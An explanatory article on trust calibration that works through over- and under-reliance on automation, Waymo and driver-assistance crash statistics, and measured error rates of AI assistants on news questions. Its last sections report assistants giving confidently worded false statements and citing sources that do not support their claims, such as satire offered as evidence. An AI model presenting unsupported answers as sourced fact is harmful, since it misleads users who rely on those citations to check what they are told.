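# Public trust in AI compared with its actual reliability: automated driving and AI-generated information

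## What does it mean to trust a machine too much or too little?

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's belief that an AI system will do what they need it to do when its failure could harm them. People often trust AI systems more or less than the systems' performance justifies. Some people refuse to ride in driverless taxis that crash less often than human drivers do. Others stop watching the road while using automated steering that requires them to watch it, or repeat a false answer from an AI assistant such as ChatGPT. Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists study these mismatches under the name "trust calibration".

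People trusted machines too much or too little before AI assistants existed. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 paper by Lee and See of the University of Iowa, collected cases from aviation, shipping and industry. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the plane. The crew of a cruise ship, the Royal Majesty, let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators trusted automation too little and rejected automated controllers, so the mills lost much of the potential benefit.

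### Trust, reliance and reliability

Reliability is how often a system performs a stated task correctly under stated conditions. Trust and reliance describe the person using the system. Reliance is the act of following the system's output or leaving the task to it.

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. They follow the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein in holding that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often get in the way, so how much people rely on a machine may not match how much they trust it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and mean to use it, yet have no time to switch it on. A passenger who is uneasy about driverless cars may still rely entirely on one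 at two in the morning because no other taxi will come.

People also compare the machine with themselves. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, participants had more confidence in their own ability than in an automated system that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. So a person who turns down a reliable machine may have judged the machine correctly but overrated their own ability.

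The terms for how people act on too much or too little trust come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. "Use" is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. "Misuse" is over-reliance, which leads people to fail to monitor the automation and to make biased decisions. "Disuse" is the neglect of automation that would have helped. "Abuse" is when designers and managers automate a job without considering how people will manage the part left to them.

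They argue that false alarms are a common cause of disuse because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of the healthy hours. Over 1,000 hours it will sound about eleven times, ten of them false. The alarm is right in 99% of the hours, but only about 9% of the times it sounds. An operator who has learned to ignore it is judging it by the second figure, and it is hard to call that a misjudgement.

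Misuse and disuse don't always come from misplaced trust. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* lists three causes. Operators may not realise they can choose between automatic and manual control, may misjudge how well one of them would perform, or may knowingly choose the option with the worse expected result. Better information about the machine's reliability helps only with the second cause.

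### Calibrated trust, and why it is not enough

Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability for the task and conditions at hand. Overtrust is trust above that level, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust below it. They also consider how finely trust follows the machine's performance. Trust has poor resolution if large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. It lacks functional specificity if a user trusts an assistant equally to translate a letter and to cite a court case. It lacks temporal specificity if a driver's trust stays the same when the car passes from a clear motorway into roadworks.

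An example with numbers shows why these additions matter. An assistant answers 100 questions, 90 of them correctly. A user accepts 87 of the right answers and 8 of the 10 wrong ones. Over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs that the user accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right outputs that the user rejects:

over-reliance = 8 ÷ 10 = 80%

under-reliance = 3 ÷ 90 = 3.3%

Discrimination is the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, case by case. A simple measure is the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones. For this user, that is 96.7% minus 80%, or 16.7 percentage points. The table compares this user with three others who use the same assistant.

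| User | Right answers accepted (of 90) | Wrong answers accepted (of 10) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user above | 87 | 8 | 80% | 3.3% | 16.7 |
| Accepts everything | 90 | 10 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Rejects ten answers at random (on average) | 81 | 9 | 90% | 10% | 0 |
| Spots most errors | 87 | 2 | 20% | 3.3% | 76.7 |

Suppose the user who accepts everything also believes, correctly, that the assistant is 90% accurate. This user's trust is calibrated on average, but every error still gets through. The user who rejects 10% of answers at random looks more prudent and has an acceptance rate equal to the assistant's reliability, but out of every 100 answers, this user rejects on average nine right ones and only one wrong one.

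A model's confidence in its own answers can also be a poor guide to their reliability. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, imagine a model that attaches a confidence of 60% to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help users tell which answers to believe. The usual statistic, expected calibration error, doesn't detect this problem and would be zero for the 60% model. To compute it, researchers group answers by stated confidence, take the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) applied this statistic both to models' confidence and to people's confidence in the models' answers, so the two can be compared on the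 same scale.

Reporting over-reliance as a percentage also doesn't show whether the user could have done better. Many experiments therefore have people answer first, then see the AI's advice, then make a final decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of human reliance on AI, 20 of which used this sequence, and describes two ratios that depend on the first answer. Relative self-reliance measures how often people kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Relative AI reliance measures how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right.

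Suppose the user with 80% over-reliance started with the right answer to four of the ten questions the assistant got wrong, then kept it on two and gave it up on two. On the other six, the user started with a wrong answer and accepted the assistant's. Relative self-reliance is then two out of four, or 50%. Six of the eight errors the user accepted replaced another wrong answer, and only a check against an outside source would have helped with those.

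All of these ratios can be calculated only if someone knows the correct answers. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object that researchers now apply trust calibration to decisions where nobody knows them. In their example, a hiker asks an AI tool which path to take with a storm coming, and the tool recommends the shorter one. The hiker follows it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on wet ground and suffers a head injury. The tool was right about the distance, but that was not the main question. The objection is a good one for advice about careers or investments, but much weaker for crash rates and factual questions, where the task is definite and somebody can count the failures.

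### When not checking is reasonable

A person who accepts an output unchecked has not necessarily made a mistake, even if the output turns out to be wrong. Checking takes time and effort. Leaving it out is reasonable when

chance of error × loss from an error < cost of checking.

Suppose someone at dinner asks an assistant what year a film came out. The chance of error is 10%, being wrong would cause 2 dollars' worth of embarrassment, and looking it up elsewhere would take a dollar's worth of time. The expected loss from an error is 20 cents, so it makes sense to accept the answer without checking. Now suppose a nurse asks for the maximum dose of a drug. The assistant is wrong on only 1% of such questions, but an overdose would do 100,000 dollars' worth of harm, and consulting the hospital's reference book would cost 5 dollars. The expected loss is 1,000 dollars, so the nurse should check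 the book, even though the assistant is wrong only a tenth as often on dosage questions as on film dates.

Some people already adjust their trust to the stakes. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of program behind an AI assistant, and a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that it presents as fact. One respondent wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but lowered the figure to 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. This is a sensible rule for deciding when to check an answer, but it is muddled as a statement of belief, because the assistant's reliability does not change with the stakes.

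The rule above assumes that a check always finds the error. A check that finds only half of the errors is worth half as much. The rule also works best with the chance of error for the particular answer, so discrimination helps. In the earlier example of 100 questions with 10 errors, if each error costs 8 dollars and each perfect check costs 1 dollar, checking nothing costs 80 dollars and checking everything costs 100. A user who knows only the average error rate should therefore check nothing. But if 8 of the errors fall among 20 questions about obscure facts, and the user can recognise those questions, checking only those 20 costs 20 dollars and leaves two errors costing 16, for a total of 36 dollars.

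Whether someone relies on AI too much can also depend on whose losses are counted. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI, or give it to the AI and check the result. In the paper's illustrative settings, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The worker gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure. If doing the task by hand takes 2.5 units of effort, the worker nets an average of 2.0 units from manual work and 3.1 from handing the task over unchecked. Checking would raise that further for a worker who is good at finding errors, but for one who is bad at it, the benefit would not justify any effort spent checking. The employer has more at stake in each outcome and bears only part of the burden of the worker's effort, so its average return falls from 6.75 units to 4.9 when the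 worker hands the task over unchecked. The worker has no false beliefs about the AI, so telling them how often it fails would change nothing, but making checks easier or having the worker bear more of the loss might.

A tool's value can depend more on how much effort its output takes to check than on its accuracy. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, points out that a tool for extracting fields from documents is worth using even if a person reviews every output, because a glance takes much less effort than doing the extraction. In work that consists mostly of judgement, checking an output takes nearly as much effort as deciding the matter afresh, so the tool saves little.

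### Levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels that formally define who does the checking.

| Level | What the system does while engaged | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drive, handling the rest and supervising |
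| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervise at all times and take over without warning if needed |
| 3 | Drives itself in limited conditions | Take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives itself within a defined area and conditions, and reaches a safe stop unaided | Nothing |
| 5 | Drives itself wherever a human could | Nothing |

The automation level describes how driving is divided between the person and the system, not how well the system drives. Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise are Level 2 driver assistance systems. A Level 2 system may steer for hours without a mistake, but it is still Level 2 because it is designed for a person to catch its mistakes. Waymo's taxis are Level 4 and carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat.

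Trusting too much therefore means something different at Level 2 than at Level 4. A Level 2 driver relies too much on the car by looking away from the road. The checking rule is strict here because an error, though very unlikely in any given minute, could kill several people, some of them outside the car, and looking at the road takes almost no effort. The driver also can't predict which minutes will be dangerous, so having the right level of trust on average gives little protection. A Level 4 passenger has nothing to supervise and decides only once, before the ride, whether to trust the car. The sensible comparison is with the human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. Someone who turns down the safer ride trusts the car too little if they think it is more dangerous, but not if they just like to drive.

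### How an AI assistant produces an answer

An assistant's answers come from a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The software picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Developers first set the numbers by having the model predict the next token across an enormous body of writing, then adjust them so that the answers score well with human raters or automatic graders. This process of generating text does not include checking statements against the world, though developers can connect the model to a search engine or other tools. The model almost always gets grammar, tone and the usual shape of an answer right because these patterns recur in millions of documents, but a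 rare fact may appear only once or not at all. Yona and colleagues give the example of a question about which American television station first showed a certain Canadian reality series. A model whose training text lacked this fact can still supply a plausible name in a confident sentence, because it has learned what the names of American stations look like.

The model's internal probabilities carry some information about whether an answer is true, but not enough to filter out the errors. Researchers measure how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation 1.0. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, scores for factual questions mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a model with a score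 of 0.71 that was wrong on 25% of questions. Bringing its errors down to 5% by withholding answers when it was unsure meant also withholding 52% of its right answers. Few developers would accept losing that many, so their models answer anyway, and users have to do much of the work of telling right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues would rather have the model answer and say how unsure it is. That helps only if the hedges vary from answer to answer, since a model that hedges everything is no more useful for this than one that always reports 60% confidence.

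### How researchers measure trust

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people. A typical questionnaire has them rate how dependable a system seems on a five-point scale. A rating of four out of five can't be compared with an accuracy of 90%, so the rating alone can't show overtrust. It may not predict behaviour either. Lee and See report an experiment in which people whom a questionnaire had marked as prone to complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while those marked as less prone caught 18.7%. People may also not distinguish between the concepts that researchers ask about. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the United Kingdom a series of AI assessments of skin lesions ("XAI" is AI that comes with explanations). Participants rated their trust in each prediction,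 its trustworthiness and its accuracy, and had great difficulty telling the three apart. This is a reason to ask people how many answers out of 100 they expect to be right, since that number can be compared directly with the system's reliability.

Other researchers measure behavior, such as whether people accept an answer, switch to it, look it up, or take their eyes off the road. This measures reliance directly but doesn't show the reason for it, so the two-in-the-morning passenger would count as trusting. Laboratory tasks also have problems. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or online crowd workers, and about a third of the studies simulated the AI. Because 13 of the studies measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance, researchers will tend to find more overtrust, whatever the true balance is.

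Measuring willingness to ride or to pay falls somewhere between asking people whether they trust a machine and watching how they use it. Researchers ask whether people would get into a driverless car, or how much extra they would spend on one. The answers depend on how safe people believe the car is, but also on their income, how much they enjoy driving, and how they feel about the company or about taxi drivers' jobs. If the question is hypothetical, people can refuse without giving anything up. Real bookings avoid that problem, but they come only from people who live where the service runs and were willing to try it.

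## How safe are driverless taxis and driver-assistance systems?

Waymo is the only American operator of driverless cars that publishes enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate a crash rate. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

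| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in the vehicle being counted | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

People outside the car also benefit, as crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% rarer and those that injured cyclists were 86% rarer. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, but the evidence about deaths is much weaker, and there is hardly any evidence for most other fleets.

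### How Waymo makes the comparison

The crash data come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, when an automated vehicle crashes. Until June 2025, companies had to report even the slightest contact. Waymo selects the crashes in which someone alleged an injury or an airbag opened, whoever was at fault. It classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, including people outside its car. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked, because police records don't include such vehicles either. It needs the police report to confirm a serious injury. Cases without one stay in an "unknown" category, so the count of serious crashes may rise later.

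Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles and excluding motorways. It counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. When a Waymo hits a human-driven car, only the Waymo's miles go into Waymo's total, so the comparable human rate is one per 100 miles. Counting crashes instead would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are, since the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

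NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo divides the human injury-crash rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the human benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the benchmark instead of 82% lower. The figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments don't include this correction, so the 95% figure does not depend on it.

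The last adjustment accounts for where the cars drive. If a city's centre has 6 crashes per million miles and its outskirts have 2, with half of all human driving in each, the city average is 4. For a taxi fleet that does 80% of its driving in the centre, the fair benchmark is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2. Waymo makes this calculation using many small areas. It can't do the same for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

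Waymo's confidence intervals come from the Poisson distribution, which describes how much a count of rare events varies by chance. Its 95% reduction in serious crashes amounts to 55 fewer, which implies three crashes where about 58 were expected. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%. For crashes with any injury, with roughly 183 crashes against 1,024 expected, the range is narrower, from 79% to 85%. These intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's count but not for errors in the benchmark.

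### What outside researchers found

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with the reporting problem differently in *Rise of the machines*, an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They left the human figures unadjusted and removed the automated cars' trivial crashes. To identify these, they read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. Of the crashes they kept, 64 involved Waymo's driverless cars, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers, with an interval from 60% to 75%.

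This method depends on judgement, but it can be checked against the federal reports, which sometimes note police involvement. Teoh and colleagues found such notes for 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybes" and 16% of the "no" crashes. They conclude that their count, if anything, made the automated cars look worse than they were. But the "no" group is by far the largest, so even 16% of it adds many crashes. Applying those shares to Waymo's driverless crashes gives about 83 with police involvement, not 64, which lowers the advantage from 68% to a still large 59%. The new figure is rough, because an officer can attend a crash without filing a report, but it suggests that the 68% estimate is less cautious than it looks.

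Estimates of Waymo's safety in San Francisco depend heavily on the choice of human benchmark. Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS estimated that Waymo's injury crash rate there was about 76% below the human rate, based on only five Waymo crashes. Waymo's own estimate is 90% below. The human rate was 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in the first comparison and 6.71 in the second, or about 4.6 before correcting for unreported crashes. The IIHS benchmark covered the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the crowded streets where its taxis mostly drive. Waymo's benchmark is the better match for a downtown taxi, but it relies more on modelling.

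Much of the advantage comes from the cars starting fewer crashes. Waymo reports 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. The gap is narrower for rear-end crashes, with 88 for Waymo and 169 for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, although this figure is based on two crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found the same pattern across all American operators. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them, while for human drivers the two happened equally often.

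Other people's mistakes explain many of the crashes that remain. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* covers 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or opened an airbag, many of which involved serious errors by another driver. The IIHS estimates that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human drivers, though the interval just includes no difference. This is some evidence against the suspicion that Waymo's cars invite collisions by braking abruptly, which would make rear-end crashes more frequent.

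Insurance claims are another way to check safety, and they come closer to measuring fault because they depend on who has to pay. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's claims over 25.3 million miles with those of human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers overall. Compared with human drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, so the newness of Waymo's vehicles explains little of the difference.

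Insurers want more data before they use these findings to set prices. NAMIC, an American association of mutual insurers, called for credible data on the frequency, severity and cause of losses and on repair costs, according to Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*. A car that rarely crashes can still be expensive to insure if minor collisions damage costly sensors, so insurance cost is not a direct measure of safety.

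### Do they kill fewer people?

Deaths are so rare per mile that even a bad driver will usually cover a great distance without causing one. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, worked out how far a fleet would have to go to prove itself. If R is the chance of completing a mile without a death and C is the level of confidence wanted, then the number of death-free miles needed is

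miles = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R).

Driverless cars would have had to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

NHTSA (2026) estimates the rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the required distance is 2.996 ÷ 0.000000011, or 272 million miles, slightly more than Waymo's 271.3 million. At the rate of 0.99 that NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives for the first quarter of 2026, it would be 303 million miles.

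But the formula assumes that nobody has died, and at least two people have died in crashes involving Waymos. In January 2025 an SUV travelling at high speed hit vehicles stopped at a red light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes it as the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of an empty Waymo that was slowing for a pedestrian. Another driver then ran over and killed the motorcyclist and fled, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025). Neither death looks like Waymo's fault, but the human benchmark also includes drivers who were not at fault, so both deaths have to count. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car threw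 him into a passing Waymo (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026), but that was after the period these figures cover.

At the 2025 national rate, 271.3 million miles of driving would result in 3.0 deaths. The confidence interval for a count of two deaths runs from 0.24 to 7.2, so Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from 92% below the national rate to more than twice as high.

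The national rate is a poor benchmark, though, because it includes motorways and lorries and counts deaths per mile, not fatal crashes per vehicle. Teoh and colleagues provide a better one. In the cities they studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on ordinary streets, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, six fatal crashes would be expected over Waymo's distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. This evidence is suggestive, and stronger than the comparison with the national rate, but it narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. One more fatal crash would weaken it considerably. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small.

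Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles a fleet must drive to detect a given improvement with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success. A fleet 20% less deadly than human drivers would need 11 billion miles. Their formula gives about 1.1 billion for a fleet half as deadly. Quartz (2026) put Waymo's total at just over 220 million miles at the end of March, so the fleet drove about 50 million in the following quarter. At that pace, it needs another four years to reach 1.1 billion. By then, much of the mileage will have been driven with software that is no longer in use.

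### Objections to the figures

One complaint is that Waymo evaluates its own safety. Hawkins reported in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (2026) that some safety advocates call the company's data incomplete. Waymo publishes the federal report number of every crash it counts, so anyone can repeat the analysis, and journals have peer-reviewed its methods. The IIHS study also helps answer the complaint, but only partly, because it too took its mileage from Waymo and its crash descriptions from the operators. Those descriptions can mislead. Jang had a language model read them and decide which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle, but the model reached that conclusion in only seven.

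The average human driver is also an easy benchmark to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. Waymo replies that this is how people really drive, and that nobody records how many miles they drive sober. But Waymo's rate would still be lower if the benchmark excluded those drivers. Suppose impaired and reckless drivers caused half of all injury crashes and drove no miles at all, which is unrealistically generous to the remaining drivers. The benchmark would fall from 3.77 to 1.89, and Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower. For an alert, sober person deciding whether to drive or take a Waymo, the comparison with unimpaired, careful drivers is the right one, and Waymo's rate is probably between 64% and 82% lower than theirs.

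Empty cars account for part of Waymo's advantage in injury crashes. A human-driven car always has someone in it who could be injured, but 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS comparison had no one aboard. Of the crashes with people in the Waymo, 45% caused an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 19% of the crashes in which the Waymo was empty. If every crash had followed the pattern of the occupied cars, Waymo's advantage on this measure would be about 66% instead of 75%. Jang similarly estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in how often crashes cause injury. Waymo points out that its airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes fell by 82% as well.

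The figures also don't cover motorways. Waymo excludes them from both sides of the comparison, which makes it fair for the roads it covers, but a good record on city streets doesn't establish a good one at 70 miles per hour. The figures also include little or no driving in snow, because none of the five cities gets much of it.

Some critics judge robotaxis by citywide injury and death totals. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* (2026) reports that traffic injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, and deaths from 26 to 27. (It gives the rise in injuries as 2.6%, but the counts give 0.4%.) These totals are weak evidence about the cars because Waymo accounts for so little of the driving. In 2024 it drove 13.5 million miles in the San Francisco area, while human drivers in the surrounding urban region drove 10.5 billion on comparable roads,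 nearly 800 times as many. The totals are still evidence against any suggestion that robotaxis have already made a city safe. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, argues that there are better ways to prevent fatal crashes in any case. This argument is about public policy and would hold even if Waymo's cars never crashed.

The strongest objection to crash data is that they miss errors that are not crashes. The Verge noted in 2024 that driverless cars have blocked ambulances, run red lights and driven into construction zones. A taxi that holds up an ambulance for five minutes may cause a death without touching anyone, and driving into a flooded street counts as a crash only if the taxi hits something. Waymo says its data include any collision that a stopped taxi causes and is involved in. This is true, but the data still leave out harm caused by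 delaying an ambulance.

Federal regulators do act on such errors. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its taxis had repeatedly passed stopped school buses illegally. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* ranks the episode as the company's most serious regulatory crisis of the year. Illegally passing a school bus appears in crash statistics only if it causes a crash. Teoh and colleagues report that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, has also opened an inquiry into a Waymo that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. These cases show that a car can outperform the average driver overall and still fail at something every licensed driver knows, but they don't overturn the crash rates.

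### Other driverless fleets

Waymo's safety record doesn't necessarily apply to its competitors. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, used mileage filed with California regulators to compare crash rates in San Francisco. Waymo had a lower crash rate than human ride-hail drivers over about a million driverless miles. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had a significantly higher rate than those drivers over about 750,000 driverless miles. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and the company stopped driverless operation that month. NHTSA later found that Cruise had failed to report the crash fully, although all comparisons of this kind rely on operators to file honest reports.

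In the IIHS data, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had ten crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, compared with 89 for Waymo. Zoox's record could be very good or very bad, depending on how far its cars drove. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), nobody can know how often cars from companies other than Waymo crash, because their mileage is unknown.

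Tesla's robotaxis had driven only about 380,000 miles without a driver by late July 2026, according to 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the American site Electrek. Human drivers would have had about 1.4 injury crashes over that distance at Waymo's five-city benchmark rate, so even a record with no injuries would prove little. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, Tesla would need about 800,000 miles without an injury to show with 95% confidence that it beats that benchmark.

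Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis in China, where the American reporting rules do not apply. The total rides or kilometres a company reports do not show how safe its taxis are. To compare these companies with Waymo, researchers would need crash counts based on a stated definition and a benchmark for human drivers on the same Chinese streets. A passenger who trusts every driverless taxi because Waymo's are safe shows what Lee and See called poor resolution.

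### Driver assistance

The evidence is less encouraging for Level 2 systems, which a driver must supervise. IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, used police-reported crashes and insurance claims to compare Nissan and BMW cars that had partial automation with similar cars that lacked it. In 2024 they reported no convincing evidence that the automation prevented crashes. Automatic emergency braking, by contrast, cuts crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead by about half. Manufacturers often sell the two together, so buyers can easily credit partial automation for crashes that emergency braking prevented.

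A system that steers well can still make little difference to safety, because it works mostly on motorways, where crashes are already rare, and because it changes the driver's task from driving to supervising. IIHS warns that supervising is monotonous, which wears down people's attention, and that many people trust the technology too much.

Tesla's own figures look far better. For years the company has published the distance its cars travel per crash with Autopilot switched on, next to a much shorter distance for American drivers in general. The main problem with this comparison is that the two figures cover different mixes of roads. Suppose a car has 0.2 crashes per million miles on motorways and 1.0 on city streets, and that the automation makes no difference. If drivers do 90% of their assisted miles on motorways, the assisted rate is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.28. If only 30% of their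 other miles are on motorways, the unassisted rate is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.76. The assisted rate is then 63% lower, even though the automation has prevented no crashes.

A comparison with all American drivers is also uneven because their cars are older on average and the two sets of figures may use different definitions of a crash. Figures like Tesla's are more informative when they separate motorways from city streets and compare the same models with the system on and off. Even then, drivers choose when to switch it on, and may well do so mainly on easy stretches of road.

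Crash rates for driver-assistance systems measure the car and the driver together, so they can't show how reliable the system would be alone. Suppose the system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and an attentive driver corrects 999 out of 1,000 mistakes, so that together they crash once every million miles. If the driver sees that figure, relaxes and starts catching only 9 mistakes in 10, they will crash once every 10,000 miles.

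## How often is the information AI assistants give wrong?

How often AI assistants are wrong depends on the question, the model, whether the model can search the web, and what counts as an error. The best models of late 2026 get about 97% of simple questions right on the first try. On questions that only a specialist could answer, one leading model is wrong about 12% of the time. Another is wrong about 2% of the time but gives no full answer to half of the questions. The best-known figure for answers about the news is that 45% had a serious fault. Fewer than half of those faulty answers had major accuracy problems, and the companies have since replaced the models that produced them.

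### Answers about the news

The 45% figure comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. They all asked the same 30 questions, which came from their audiences, and some added their own. This produced more than 3,000 answers, including 2,709 rated answers to the shared questions. Journalists checked whether each answer was accurate, was supported by its sources, separated opinion from fact, gave enough context, and avoided adding a slant that its sources lacked.

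At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of answers. Sourcing was a significant problem in 31% and accuracy in 20%, while 14% seriously lacked context. Many answers had more than one fault. The 45% includes every answer with a significant accuracy problem, so 25% of all answers had a serious fault of some other kind but no major inaccuracy.

An answer has a sourcing fault if the cited page does not support the claim, or if the answer cites nothing a reader could verify, even if the claim is true. Many of these faults came from Gemini, which had serious sourcing faults in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the share of answers with any serious fault falls from 45% to about 34%. The four assistants had similar rates of serious accuracy faults, from 18% to 22%.

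The broadcasters also began each question with an instruction such as "Use DW sources where possible" (DW is a German broadcaster). Few ordinary users do this, and it may have increased the number of sourcing faults by pushing the assistants to credit a particular outlet. But a bad citation makes a claim harder for the user to check, even when the claim is true. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini cited a satirical Radio France segment as evidence and linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information.

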